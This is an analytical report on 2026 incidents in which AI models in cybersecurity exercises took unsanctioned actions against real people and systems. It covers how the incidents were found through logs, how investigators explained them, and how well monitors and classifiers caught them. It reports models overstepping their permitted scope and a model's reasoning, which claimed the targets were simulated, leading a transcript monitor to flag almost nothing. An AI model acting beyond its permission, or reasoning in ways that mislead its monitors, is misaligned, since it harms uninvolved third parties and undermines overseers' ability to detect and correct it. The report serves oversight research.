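Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) to study questions that nobody can check another way. These included whether a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, whether it was reasoning about its grader, and whether it had negative emotions that it didn't express. Most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools. The warnings are sensible, but they make it hard to settle any question with such findings.

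Anthropic has explained one release decision in some detail, citing test scores and the experience of staff but nothing found inside the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than training runs normally vary, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers it a mistake to have removed the tasks.

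Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network are hard to reproduce in a day, whichever kind of evidence the reviewers collect.

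### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models in cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and systems outside the exercises. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards used on released models.

AISI found its incident through network monitoring. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an alert on 28 July showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They searched the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI thinks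 monitoring designed to watch the tests live could have caught them sooner.

Anthropic found its incidents in stored transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three on 30 July, after Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found runs with internet access that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no further incidents as severe. Evidence of the fourth incident had been in the logs for about seven months, so an auditor should ask who reads a developer's logs as well as whether they exist.

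Outsiders had noticed some of the damage as it happened. In AISI's case, a software project's maintainer refused a malicious code change. In one of Anthropic's cases, a public software repository removed a malicious package within an hour. But the investigations started from an internal alert and an internal search. Attribution, features and circuits played no part in discovering any of the incidents.

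Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that both gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved by permitted means. The interpretability findings in the Mythos 5 system card came out a month before AISI's incident, but counting the lack of warning as a failure of the tools would be unfair, because nobody had used them to investigate this question.

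### How investigators explained the incidents

The hardest question was whether Mythos 5 believed that its targets were simulated, as it kept writing in its reasoning. In July, Anthropic accepted those statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. By then it had four further results on its own Mythos 5 incident:

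| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Other copies of the model judged each piece of evidence separately | They took 79% of it as a sign of a real system, whereas the model had done so about 1% of the time during the incident |
| Replays with stronger signs that the internet was real | At one decision, the model mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
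| NLA descriptions of activations | For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that they were real |
| Similarity of activations to those that precede words such as "perhaps" | Raised at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text |

The copies and the replays use only text, and they make a strong case that the model could recognise the evidence but didn't act on it. Anthropic considers the two results from activations inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model had doubts it didn't express. NLA descriptions can contain made-up claims. Some described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing one out at the time, so these descriptions may just paraphrase the text.

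For the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning, questions and replays were enough to find the problem. The model had correctly identified its target as a real company. Adding proof of this to the replays barely changed how often it engaged with the company's system (67%, compared with 69%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%. The model had acted on the wrong assumption that it had permission. That fault needs a different remedy from ignoring evidence that the target was real.

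Anthropic ranks its methods by trust, in roughly the reverse of the claimed order. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about replays and interpretability. Anthropic seems to trust the written reasoning too much, given that it had misled the company in July. The replays probably deserve more weight than the other methods, because they compare the same model under different conditions, and Anthropic says it has the most confidence in such comparisons.

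AISI's researchers reached a similar diagnosis of their own incident by working from text. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model continued in every sample. When asked, it usually said that continuing would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The two organisations shared their findings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that investigators could reach the diagnosis without activations.

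Neither text nor activations revealed where the behaviour came from. The best lead came from training another version of the model on a wider range of the tasks that teach limits. That version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic still has no definitive root cause. The claimed order doesn't include training experiments like this one, and few people outside the developer could run them.

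### When more evidence misleads a monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor is a language model that reads transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of actions in the full Mythos 5 transcript, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

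The opposite happened with an unreleased research model. The monitor would have caught that incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. A fuller record can therefore make a monitor better or worse, depending on whether the added material is honest. In the most serious case, it would have been wrong to assume that each extra layer of evidence adds assurance.

The classifiers that normally stop people from using Anthropic's models for hacking would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. Anthropic calls their outputs "probe classifier scores", so they probably come from activations. If so, this is the best result for feature-level evidence in any of the incidents. But the classifiers detect hacking in general, and they also flagged many turns in which the models were still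 doing the exercise as intended. Testers switch them off because they would stop the legitimate tests as well as the incidents.

### What a record of incidents leaves out

All of these incidents were found through logs, but that doesn't show that logs are the best evidence for finding failures. Every run had a transcript, whereas analysts examined activations only after someone had discovered a problem. The four Anthropic incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts. If a team had analysed the activations for 10,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, its chance of including even one of the seven would have been about 1 in 7,000, so it would almost certainly have missed the incidents even if activations were perfect evidence.

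A fair comparison would apply each kind of evidence to the same runs, or assign circuit studies to releases at random. The incidents don't provide such a comparison. They are also not all independent, because all four of Anthropic's occurred in exercises from one outside partner and involved the same kind of configuration error, and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions in AISI's.

The record is also biased towards failures that are visible in text. Anthropic found it hard to tell from the research model's actions alone that any harm had occurred. A failure that left even less trace would not appear in the record, so it couldn't count in favour of internal evidence, even if that evidence might have exposed it.

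Organisations also decide what to search for and what to publish. Anthropic published its first disclosure nine days after one by OpenAI and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, so the cluster of incidents that summer partly reflects how many people had started looking. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation, which should reduce this problem for the incidents already known. The investigation can't reveal anything other companies have found but not published.

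No one counts the failures that interpretability prevents, either. In one of the few public cases of developers debugging a model with an NLA, the model had answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so the NLA may not have been necessary. But if a developer corrects such data before release, no incident follows, and whichever method found the problem gets no credit.
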